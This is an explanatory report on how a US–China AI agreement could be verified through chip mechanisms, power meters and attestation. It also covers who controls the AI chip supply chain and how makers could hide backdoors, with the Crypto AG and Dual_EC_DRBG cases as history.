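# Who controls the verification equipment in a possible US–China agreement on AI

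## What would a US–China AI agreement have to check, and why does it matter who makes the equipment?

Verification is how each country in an international agreement checks whether the others are keeping their promises. No agreement between the United States and China limits advanced artificial intelligence today, but researchers have worked out in some detail how the two countries could verify one. Many of their proposals rely on hardware. Some use functions inside AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models in data centres. Others attach recording devices to the chips or put sensors in the buildings that house them.

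Relying on hardware creates a problem because American companies design much of this equipment or license the technology in it. China could fear that a device that reports on its compliance also reports on other activities, or lets Washington switch the machines off. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

### Why rivals would want checks at all

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test powerful new models before releasing them widely. The tests would assess how far a model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and the developer would have to deal with any risk they showed to be unmanageable. The US and China could both favour such a rule. But testing takes time, and a country that waits while its rival does not will fall behind, and may still face a dangerous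 model from that rival.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares this kind of deadlock to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore betray, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Verification offers a way out because a state that can see what its rival is doing can make its own restraint conditional on its rival's. In 2025, Baker and colleagues observed that lawmakers in both countries already appeared to be backing away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind.

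Satellites and spies can reveal roughly what a state is building, including its data centres and power supply, but they give little reliable knowledge of the computations inside. Harack and colleagues therefore think that the state being checked has to help. They call that state the prover, and the one that examines the evidence the verifier. In a reciprocal agreement each country is both, so the United States would have to demonstrate its own compliance to China while it checked China's. A prover can refuse to help, but Baker and colleagues suggest that others could then presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

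### The four things to check

Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. They divide the verifier's task into four goals.

1. The declared models and outputs came about as the prover claims. Without evidence of this, the prover could hand over a harmless model for testing and give its users a different one.
2. The declared models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires. In the example above, this is the weapons test itself.
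3. The prover has accounted for all the use of its known data centres. A site that spends three weeks of the month on a declared model could spend the fourth on a secret one.
4. The prover has no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips that could do the same work together.

The first two goals are of little use without the last two, since a state could honestly declare its harmless projects and run the rest elsewhere. A sensor in a declared building cannot by itself find an undeclared one. Even meeting all four goals would not guarantee that a model is safe. A verifier might prove that a model used less computing than the treaty allows, but the model might still be dangerous because the negotiators picked the wrong threshold.

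Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle meet these goals on its own if fully built. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These need little new technology, but nobody can predict how well they would work against a government that picks loyal accomplices. The other three depend on equipment: security features inside the AI chips, network taps (separate devices that record the data passing between chips), and analog sensors such as power meters.

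None of the equipment is ready for this use. The RAND working paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed and is based on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, acknowledges that the hardware layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Both are judgements about designs, and much of the technology has not yet been tested against a determined attacker.

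### One meter, two fears

A power meter is the simplest instrument on the list. AI chips draw far more electricity when working than when idle, so the power flowing into a data centre gives a rough measure of how much computing is done there.

Suppose a Chinese site has 10,000 chips, each accounting for about one kilowatt at full load, and the operator has declared jobs that should keep 8,000 of them busy for a month. Ignoring the smaller draw of idle chips, the site's power meter should read about 8 megawatts. If it reads 10, the other 2,000 chips have been running undeclared work, and the United States can ask for an explanation. Baker and colleagues propose this sort of accounting for the third goal. They would combine it with a separate set of physically secured chips that re-run parts of the declared work to check that the declarations are accurate.

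Who should build the meter? If China does, American inspectors have to consider that its software might shave a fifth off every reading, in which case 10 megawatts would appear as 8 and the secret job would vanish. Arms-control specialists use the word authentication for the verifier's assurance that equipment and its data are genuine. (It has nothing to do with passwords here.)

If the United States builds the meter, that worry largely goes away, but China would have a sealed American box on the power supply of a sensitive site. A meter that takes thousands of readings a second, when one a minute would be enough, might pick up patterns that reveal what the chips are computing. A hidden radio could transmit those patterns. If the box has any connection to the circuit breakers, it could also cut the power. The host's assurance that equipment does nothing beyond its agreed task is called certification.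 The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, faced both problems when they considered instruments for inspecting nuclear weapons.

Both fears concern the same unknown, namely what is inside the box. The builder knows and the other side does not. In a reciprocal agreement, with a meter in each country, the choice of builder has these results:

| Site of the meter | If the United States makes it | If China makes it |
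|---|---|---|
| Chinese data centre, with the United States as verifier | China fears spying or sabotage | The United States fears false readings |
| US data centre, with China as verifier | China fears false readings | The United States fears spying or sabotage |

If American companies supply the meters at both ends, China has both of the remaining fears and the United States has neither, even if the agreement gives them equal duties. If each country installs its own meters on the other's territory, each would trust the readings it receives but distrust the meter it hosts. If each builds the meters for its own sites, each would distrust the readings it receives instead. All of these arrangements leave two fears, and the choice of maker only decides who has them. To remove a fear, the country that did not build the meter needs some way to examine it or a part in building it.

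This is an acute form of what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. The openness a state needs to demonstrate compliance may make it less secure, or its government may believe it does. They regard this tradeoff as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. To address the security risk, Baker and colleagues want extensive vetting of taps and sensors. Where a verification device can also enforce the rules, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

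### From a meter to a chip

Engineers can take a power meter apart to inspect it, but an AI chip is much harder to inspect because it has tens of billions of transistors. The chip also handles the models and data that the prover wants to protect. Yet it is in the best position to record its own activity. In one table, Baker and colleagues rate features inside the chip as providing the most transparency of any layer and list untrusted suppliers among that layer's severe security challenges.

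A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or attached to an AI chip that reports on or restricts how someone uses the chip. Members of the US Congress have proposed requiring exported chips to have one kind, which checks the chip's location. Other mechanisms would build on security features that many chips already have for commercial reasons.

The chip's maker normally keeps a signing key, a secret number that lets whoever holds it approve software or statements so that devices accept them as genuine. The chip contains a matching public number that can be used to check an approval but not to create one. Under secure boot, the chip uses this public number to check its start-up software and runs only what the keyholder has approved. An agreement could use secure boot to make every chip load an agreed program that logs the chip's work.

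A running chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity, its software or the work it has done. The chip signs with its own secret, typically one that traces back to the factory, and the verifier uses the maker's records to confirm that the signature comes from a real chip. Confidential Computing is a set of hardware features that let a program run on private data while hiding the data from the machine's operator. A bank might use it to hide customer records from the cloud company whose computers it rents. Under an agreement, the same features might let an agreed test run on a secret model and release only the result.

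At each of these steps, both governments depend on the maker. Whoever holds the signing key could approve a second version of the logging program that copies the prover's model. Someone with access to the factory secrets might forge an attestation. Confidential Computing hides data from the machine's operator, but it does not guarantee that the company that designed the hardware cannot read it.

A backdoor is a hidden way to read from, control or disable a device without its owner's consent. As the signing key shows, even an ordinary feature can serve as a backdoor if the wrong party controls it. A hardware-enabled mechanism differs from a backdoor in that the parties know about it and have accepted it. But a Chinese negotiator who agrees to such a mechanism risks allowing a backdoor too.

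### Where the official talks stand

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and published no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, mentions this precedent in its coverage of this year's diplomacy.

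Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing, then Washington, then Shenzhen between May and November 2026. The concrete steps on AI date from the September meeting in Washington. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not discussed. China's commerce ministry counted that month's trade round as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). So the AI talks run through a trade channel that has set aside the rules on selling the hardware.

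Trump and Xi then agreed to an incident channel and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Beijing welcomed further exchanges, but its foreign ministry treated the United Nations, rather than the bilateral channel, as the main forum, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

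Whether the US and Chinese delegations met for their AI dialogue on 27 November remains unconfirmed. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed that date. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still listed the session as due that month and argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

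Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

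The public accounts of these meetings describe nothing that requires technical verification. An incident channel carries only what each government chooses to tell the other. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could help them agree on what a proper test is, but it wouldn't let either side confirm that the other had run one.

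TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with rules on military AI. Military AI would be a hard place to start. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious work.

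## How far does the United States control the supply of AI chips?

American companies design about 95% of the world's AI computing power, but they own few of the factories and machines that produce the chips. Firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan do most of the production, and Washington influences them through export law, which gives it less control than ownership would. Inside China, however, about half of the AI computing power already comes from Chinese designs.

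Researchers add up chips of different speeds by converting them into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, counts as one, and a chip with half its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic counts as half. The measure ignores memory and software, so it is only a rough guide to how a chip performs in practice.

The 95% figure is based on *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology. It compares about 900,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips with an estimated world total of 20 million from the research institute Epoch AI. Nearly all the rest comes from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing by the data vendor WireScreen, puts Nvidia's share of data-centre AI chips at about 85%. Nvidia's share of all computing power is probably lower, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI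 Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's in-house chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the total.

### What Washington owns and what it only regulates

| Stage | Leading firms | Basis of US influence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (US); Huawei (China) | Ownership |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German parent) | Mostly ownership |
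| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan); SMIC (China) | Export law |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) | Export law and allied governments |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US); CXMT (China) | Export law, some ownership |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Export law |
| Servers | Dell, Supermicro (US); Foxconn, Asus (Taiwan); Inspur (China) | Ownership and export law |
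| Cloud services | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle (US); Alibaba, Tencent (China) | Ownership |

Engineers need specialised software to lay out a chip, and the leading programs are American. In 2025 Washington restricted their sale to China and then reversed the decision. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the restriction as a bargaining move in the trade war, unlike the limits on chipmaking machinery, which are meant to hold back Chinese production.

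The United States restricts foreign firms mainly through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and US rules are supposed to stop it from making advanced chips for Huawei. According to Rhodium Group, Huawei obtained them anyway by ordering through two obscure Chinese design firms. The Decoder reported an estimate that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies, the pieces of silicon that go into a finished chip.

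China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, is well behind TSMC. According to Epoch AI, the process that TSMC will use for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million. The main reason is lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern. US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced machines to China, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese equivalents until after 2030. But the machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, so the United States needs those governments to cooperate or has to coerce their companies. According to Rhodium Group, in mid-2025 the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still service equipment that SMIC relied on, and US officials had drafted a measure to force both countries to comply with US controls.

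High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says the leading memory suppliers are Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, with China's CXMT as their challenger. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will take 52% of the world's HBM output in 2026. The US restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but by then Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign-made stacks. TSMC is also strong in packaging, which joins memory and processor on one base, and its largest packages are growing every year.

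A server maker can be under US jurisdiction but have a Chinese owner. Aivres, for example, is a Californian company owned by China's Inspur. The United States put Inspur on its trade blacklist in 2023 but left Aivres off it. According to a New York Times investigation cited in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026), Aivres had exported more than $3 billion worth of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to South-East Asia, where they served ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese customers.

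US companies have a larger share of cloud services than of any other stage of the supply chain except design. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

### The chips China uses

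Both of those omissions are large. ChinaTalk counted every source it could find, mostly up to the end of 2025:

| Source of China's computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
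| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, calculated from what Chinese AI models would need, also came to roughly 2.8 million. The match lends the figure some support, but ChinaTalk claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

China's legal imports are mostly chips that Nvidia weakened to comply with successive US rules. By April 2025, Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million of its H20s, equivalent in processing power to only 224,000 H100s. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth, which arguably makes it better than an H100 for running finished models. The US government then blocked H20 sales, and when it allowed them again in July, the Chinese government restricted imports.

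McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that in December 2025 the US government announced it would approve sales of the much stronger H200. The conditions of the licensing policy that followed in January include independent laboratory reviews and caps on shipments, according to the trade site Forkast. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company's share of the Chinese market has dropped to zero.

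Rented capacity is the largest source and the least certain. Much of it is in South-East Asian data centres with chips that Nvidia could not sell to China, and current US rules generally allow Chinese firms to use them remotely. ChinaTalk doubts that these chips can be used for large training runs, because signals from China take time to reach them. This reason seems weak, since chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the building.

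### Where the smuggling estimate comes from

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. She does not name the source, but it is probably Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a median estimate of 466,000 chips and a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is probably not the source, because it counts H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk's count of actual chips is 378,000. Many of the smuggled chips are faster than an H100, so Epoch AI's median is about 660,000 in H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

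Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first was based on chips leaving legal channels. Epoch collected indictments and press investigations covering about 157,000 chips, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second was based on sales inside China. Epoch multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each might handle, with an allowance for buyers who import chips directly. The final estimate combines the two and gives more weight to the first.

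Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged chip diversions. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, journalists reported that the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. Most of the listed allegations have not yet been proved in court, and missing chips did not necessarily go to China.

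The detection rate matters even more. Epoch AI gives a range of 10% to 80% in its main text, but a footnote puts the upper limit at 60%, and nobody can measure the rate directly. An earlier study by the think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, using evidence such as 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI drew on that study to estimate grey-market sales, so neither estimate independently confirms the other. Large-scale smuggling is well established, but the figure of 450,000 is the middle of a very wide range.

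### How much China makes for itself

In ChinaTalk's count, Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed computing power, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller designers supply the rest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, citing Bloomberg, describes an earlier, smaller plan for up to 1.6 million dies, including those in 600,000 of the two-die 910C model. That works out at between 800,000 and a million chips.

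Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's production for the year is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much computing power, or at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100 and less than a sixth as fast as Nvidia's B300. Huawei compensates by wiring more chips together. It plans systems of 8,192 chips for late 2026 and 15,488 for late 2027, but it has not published the measurements that would show how well they work.

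The 2026 figure also depends on foreign parts. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese firms can produce. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, when it would reach about a million H100-equivalents a year. An optimistic calculation gives 12 to 18 million by 2030. US pressure on foreign memory suppliers may therefore delay Chinese production for some years without stopping it.

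Huawei's output is much larger when measured against China's own market. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Other estimates of the foreign share in 2025 are higher. WireScreen estimates that foreign suppliers accounted for about 59% of chips shipped, and ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов* cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of the market by value. Bernstein put Huawei at only a third of Nvidia's level the year before.

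The H200 decision could slow this shift but probably won't reverse it. Bernstein expected Nvidia's 2026 share to be 30–35% with H200 sales and 8% without them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that the sales would help Chinese developers in the short term but do not appear to be changing China's drive to replace American technology.

### What a mechanism in American chips would miss

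If every American-designed chip in China, including smuggled ones, had a working hardware-enabled mechanism, the mechanisms would cover 50% of the AI computing power inside the country, based on ChinaTalk's median estimates. Using Epoch AI's range for smuggling instead gives 45% to 70%. Adding chips rented abroad, and assuming they are all American-designed, raises the ChinaTalk figure to 68%.

Huawei's 2026 production alone would nearly double China's stock of computing power from Chinese-made chips. If no more American chips arrived, coverage inside China would fall from 50% to about 34% that year. If smugglers brought in another 312,000 H100-equivalents, as many as ChinaTalk estimates for 2025, coverage would fall to 41%. Neither figure accounts for chips wearing out or for the 2026 output of Huawei's Chinese competitors, which would lower coverage further.

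For training advanced models, American chips still matter more than these percentages suggest. WireScreen counts only two of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 that were trained on Chinese-made chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers helping on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. This July, Li (2026) described the same split in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

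Even so, covering half the chips would give the United States much less than half the assurance it wants, because a government that meant to cheat would run its secret work on the other half. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. A tenth of Huawei's 2026 output would be 150,000 chips, which is ample for the large-scale work that Baker and colleagues want to verify, even though Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's.

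An agreement would therefore have to cover Chinese chips too, and American verifiers would have to trust Huawei that an Ascend chip's attestations are true. China would have to trust US chip designers in the same way when verifying almost any American data centre. When proving its own compliance, China would also have to worry about the American chips it uses at home, though there would be fewer of them each year.

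These shares don't measure what the United States can do to chips that China already has. An export ban stops future shipments but doesn't remove the 1.5 million H20s already there. To read from one of those chips or switch it off, someone would need a suitable function in its hardware or software, any key that function requires, and a way to reach the chip. The United States keeps some influence after delivery, because chipmaking machines need spare parts and servicing, and Nvidia would not repair a large cluster of smuggled chips. China's rented computing power is most exposed to American pressure, because a cloud company can cut off a customer. The chips in China's own data centres are harder to reach, and they would stay there for years even if Nvidia stopped selling chips in China.

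## What hidden access could a chip's maker have?

The maker of an AI chip might be able to read the owner's data, slow the chip or disable it. If an agreement relies on the chip to report on its own work, the maker might also be able to forge or suppress those reports, or exempt its own side from a rule both sides have accepted. A maker with one of these powers does not necessarily have the others. Certification has to rule out reading and disabling because they harm the country that hosts the chip. Forged reports and exemptions deceive the verifier, so they are an authentication problem.

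A chip's maker could gain hidden access through firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its parts. Makers send out firmware updates to fix faults, and a maker that holds the signing key could approve an update with an extra function. A maker could also gain access through a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuits during design or manufacture.

A factory would find it hard to secretly add a Trojan to another company's finished design. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know of such a change, because it needs several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. A designer could more easily put a Trojan in the original design, which an honest factory would then reproduce in every chip. Comparing microscope images of the finished chips with the design would not reveal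 this Trojan, because the two would match.

| Power | Where it could come from | Signal it needs | Effect of disconnecting the chips from the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the owner's data | Firmware updates, hardware Trojans, weak encryption | Outward | Large, with exceptions |
| Disable or slow the chip | Operating licences, firmware updates, hardware Trojans | Inward, or none if a licence runs out | Blocks commands but not the end of a licence |
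| Forge or suppress reports | Signing keys, attestation services, firmware, hardware Trojans | None beyond the report itself | Very small |
| Exempt the maker's own side | Signing keys, special production batches | None | None |

### Reading data and disabling chips

To read the owner's data, the maker has to get it out of the building. One defence is an air gap, which keeps equipment off the internet. Baker and colleagues recommend it for monitoring devices, and the reasoning also holds for chips. An air-gapped device cannot easily transmit data, and outsiders cannot easily send one message to many such devices at once.

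Some information would still have to leave the site, because the verifier needs reports. If a maker could hide 1,000 bits a day in each chip's report, then at the 10,000-chip site in the earlier example, smuggling out a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at eight bits each, would take more than 2,000 years. But an encryption key is often only 256 bits long and would fit in a single report. If the maker's government had already intercepted encrypted copies of the data, the key might be all it needed to read them. Limiting the size of reports therefore protects models much better than it protects keys.

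An air gap also has drawbacks. A cluster behind one can train models but cannot answer customers' requests over the internet. Some verification methods also need a live connection. Baker and colleagues describe randomly timed queries that a chip must answer quickly to show that the agreed firmware is still running, and they warn that these may be incompatible with an air gap. A counter inside the chip that records any period without approved firmware might replace these queries, since inspectors could read it when they visit.

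To switch off a chip on command, the maker has to get a message to it, and disconnecting the site from outside networks blocks most such messages. Disconnection would not stop a harmful firmware update that the site's own staff carried in on a storage device, or a Trojan set to act on a certain date.

A chip's maker could also control it through operating licences. In the version that CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes, a chip uses up its licence as it performs operations, then slows down or switches off once it has done the authorised amount of work. The maker can cause this without a connection to the chip, by refusing to issue the next licence. If each licence covers a month's work, the whole site would be idle in about a month, even if its owner disconnected it. This makes a licence a firmer means of control than a hidden kill switch, which an owner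 might defeat by unplugging a cable. However, the two governments could share control over issuing licences.

### False reports and private exemptions

Disconnection does almost nothing to prevent a false report, because the falsification happens inside the chip or in the maker's records. A maker that kept a copy of a chip's secret signing number could produce a valid-looking attestation on an ordinary computer. Altered firmware could leave a job out of the chip's log. Baker and colleagues point out that firmware under secure boot attests to itself, so malicious firmware might conceal its properties. To rule this out, inspectors might have to examine the memory that stores the firmware, layer by layer.

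The maker may also run the attestation service that confirms chips' signatures. Whoever runs the service could approve an imitation chip, or stop recognising real chips to frame a country that had kept its promises. If an American company refused to confirm the signatures from a Chinese site, the site's work would look undeclared, and China could not prove otherwise from the chips alone. Each government could hold its own copy of the records, but it would still have to trust that the maker had compiled them honestly.

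The maker would not need any communication to exempt its own side either. It could sign the agreed firmware for its rival and a version without the logging for its own country, or it could produce a batch of chips without the mechanism.

How many chips a state would need to compromise depends on the rule it wants to break. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers this question for flexHEGs, proposed tamper-protected processors that would sit beside AI chips and prove compliance with agreed rules or enforce them. A state that wanted to evade limits on developing new models would have to compromise many devices. A few would be enough for some violations of rules on adapting or deploying existing models, and one might be enough to take a powerful model out of the protected system.

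### Why on-chip verification is the hardest case

Baker and colleagues consider features inside the AI chip the hardest to secure, partly because the same chip does the work and reports on it. An inspector who distrusts a power meter can install another without touching the computers, but the AI chips are the most expensive equipment in the building. The vendor usually has the authority to approve firmware. That authority might be transferable to a verifier, but until then both governments depend on the vendor.

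Engineers can often repair firmware with an update, but they cannot rewire a chip, and some start-up firmware is in read-only memory that nobody can edit electronically after manufacture. Researchers have found unpatchable flaws of this kind in Apple's start-up code.

The wider track record is mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a security component with a high certification. Researchers have found many vulnerabilities in SGX, a Confidential Computing technology that Intel introduced in 2015. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have all had failures in secure boot. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for Confidential Computing and for the hardware root of trust, the component that a device's other security checks depend on. Some products have improved. Bypassing an iPhone's secure boot was common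 in the early and mid-2010s, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones that had not been updated for several years.

Baker and colleagues also criticise the way companies develop chips. Experts told them that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products and are very hard to persuade to give up performance for security. Nvidia's AI chips had no region devoted solely to security functions, and the company said it had no programme to pay outsiders who report flaws. Companies that did have one rarely offered more than $100,000, even for the most serious hardware flaws. These observations date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer chips may be better.

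The flaws in this record were apparently mistakes, not backdoors, but they still matter to two governments that distrust each other. A prover physically holds its chips, so if a student can break a security feature, a state can probably do the same and falsify its own reports without the maker's help. CNAS warns that commercial mechanisms are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Because mistakes are frequent, a maker caught with a deliberate weakness could also plausibly call it an error.

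If the flaw is in the silicon, the only full remedy may be to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost with 4 million H100s, based on one study's estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips of all kinds in 2023. Replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, not counting installation and lost working time, and the number of chips has grown enormously since 2023. But operators replace their AI chips every few years anyway, so governments that waited would pay only the extra cost of more secure chips, though they would have to rely on the flawed ones in the meantime.

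### Crypto AG

The clearest evidence that governments will exploit a supplier in this way comes from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made machines for encrypting diplomatic and military messages. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had grown rich from a cipher machine that the US Army adopted in the Second World War. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* recounts that American codebreakers could read most countries' messages after the war, largely because those countries used Hagelin's equipment. The codebreakers feared that his next model would end this access.

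In 1950 William Friedman, a US Army cryptographer and a friend of Hagelin's, proposed a deal in which Hagelin would sell only machines that the Americans could break, the CIA would control sales of the stronger model, and Hagelin would receive $700,000. The officials responsible did not trust Hagelin and rejected the proposal, then a revised version in 1951. Hagelin acted as if they had accepted. He passed on details of his customers, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a prototype of the new machine.

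An unwritten understanding developed over the following years, but in 1957 Hagelin secretly sold 347 of the stronger machines to countries on the restricted list. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, each bought half of the company, which gave them control of the designs. The Germans withdrew at the end of 1993, and the CIA became the sole owner in 1994.

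The customers included Iran, India and Pakistan, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company.

The machines encrypted messages weakly enough for someone who knew the method to break them with realistic effort. Customers sent the messages over radio and other links themselves, so an intelligence agency could intercept them without a hidden transmitter in the machine. Keeping a machine off every network would have prevented this, but its owner could not then have used it to send messages. A data centre that sends encrypted data to other sites could have the same weakness, even if its chips never contact their maker.

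At least seven governments, including the American one, could exploit the flaw in Crypto AG's machines. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service knew from autumn 1993 about the company's ownership and its exports of machines with weak encryption. The service gathered technical details so that it could break the codes too, later with American consent. An English-language account, *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), adds that Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France exchanged the weakened algorithms with one another.

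Very few people knew that the CIA owned Crypto AG. Swiss federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without establishing who owned the company. In February 2020, half a century after the purchase, The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on an internal CIA history of the operation. Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) objected that the rigging of the company's machines was already known and only the documents were new.

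The GPDel report is the strongest public evidence because the committee used Swiss operational files and interviewed 32 current and former officials. It also obtained the CIA history and did not doubt its authenticity, though it found errors in the details about Switzerland. The foreign ownership, the export of weak machines and Switzerland's use of them are therefore well documented. Their effect on world events is harder to establish. University of Warwick researchers say the intercepted messages affected events including the 1978 Camp David accords and the 1956 Suez crisis, which took place 14 years before the purchase. Such claims depend heavily on the intelligence agencies' own documents, and the media had not published the full CIA history when the committee reported.

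GPDel believes that Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect its products and influence their design. The committee concluded that the government should not buy encryption equipment from foreign suppliers. But buying from a domestic supplier doesn't guarantee security either, because a second Swiss company, which SRF identified as Omnisec, sold insecure devices to the federal government.

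### Dual_EC_DRBG

Unlike the secret weaknesses in the machines Crypto AG sold, the suspected backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG was in a published standard that any cryptographer could read. Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for stretching a random starting value into a long series of "pseudorandom" numbers that nobody should be able to predict. Devices use such numbers to make encryption keys, so someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

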